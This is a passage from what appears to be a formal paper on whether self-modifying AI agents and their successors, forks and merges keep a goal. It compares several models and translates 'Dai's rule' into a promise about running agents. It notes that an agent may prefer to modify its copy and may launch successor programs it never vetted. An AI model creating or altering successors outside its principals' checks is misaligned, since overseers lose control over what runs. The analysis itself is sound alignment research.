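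An agent that forks may not satisfy Action Coordination. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a green and a red button twice, with its memory erased in between. In a version with a fork, the copies c and d learn which copy they are and press one button each. They receive $10 if both press green, $5 if both press red, and nothing otherwise. Suppose c gives d an 80 per cent chance of pressing red, whatever c does. Then c expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green. If c could press green and also modify d to press green, it would expect $10, so it would prefer the modification. The theorem does not apply, because the best response for d considered alone is red, while the best pair is green and green.

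Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only the agent's motives. An indifferent agent may still modify itself, and an operator or a faulty copy may change a successor the agent wanted to leave alone. ■K(a) would be false in all these cases.

### The models compared

| Model | Range of the quantifier | What makes a successor | Forks and merges | Which branches must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
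| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff | agents that could be built | the earlier agent builds it | neither; one successor at a time | the single line |
| Dai's rule | all programs | the earlier program accepts it | both, but only as acceptance | all |
| Orseau and Ring | none; a sum over possible contents of the window | being in the part that u evaluates | only as far as u counts copies | whatever u specifies |
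| Orseau | occupied slots | copying from slot to slot | forks only | none; rewards averaged over copies or taken from one slot |
| Demski and colleagues | possible observations | the same policy at another observation | forks if the copies observe different things; no merges | all, but only as regards motives |

Only Dai's rule gives a guarantee about every branch in a form that is easy to compare with ■K(a), so it is the best candidate for translation.

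### Turning Dai's rule into a promise about running agents

Let X be the program that a runs, and let K(x) mean "x says yes to chocolate". Let M(x) mean "x runs a program that X accepts". The result about Dai's rule then provides two of the premises we need:

- M(a), because X accepts itself;
- □∀x(M(x) → K(x)), as long as running agents do what their code specifies.

To derive ■K(a) by induction, we also need

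□∀x(M(x) → ●M(x))

which means that every successor of an agent with an acceptable program has an acceptable program too. Dai's rule does not imply this. It guarantees only that whatever such an agent *accepts*, X accepts as well. The extra premise is that an agent has no successors except those running programs that it accepted.

In the history, this premise fails at the link from b to d, assuming that d runs its code correctly. An operator may have started d's program after b refused it, or a copying error may have produced a program that b never examined, and no theorem about b's acceptance rule can exclude either case.

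The merge is less of a problem than it looks. c accepts only what X accepts, so e's program is acceptable if c accepted it. This holds even though e also continues from d, which would have accepted anything. But c has to examine everything e starts with, including what comes from d's memory.

The premise also covers less than an operator might assume. If successors are the agents that run from a's stored state, h is not among them. Then a can start h without accepting it, because Dai's rule governs how X answers a question about source code, not which programs X launches. If successors include everything a builds, the premise requires a to launch only what it has accepted, and something has to enforce that. A program that refuses every successor is also a winner. To obtain □K(a) as well, so that some successor always has the goal, we would also need to assume that a's line never dies out.
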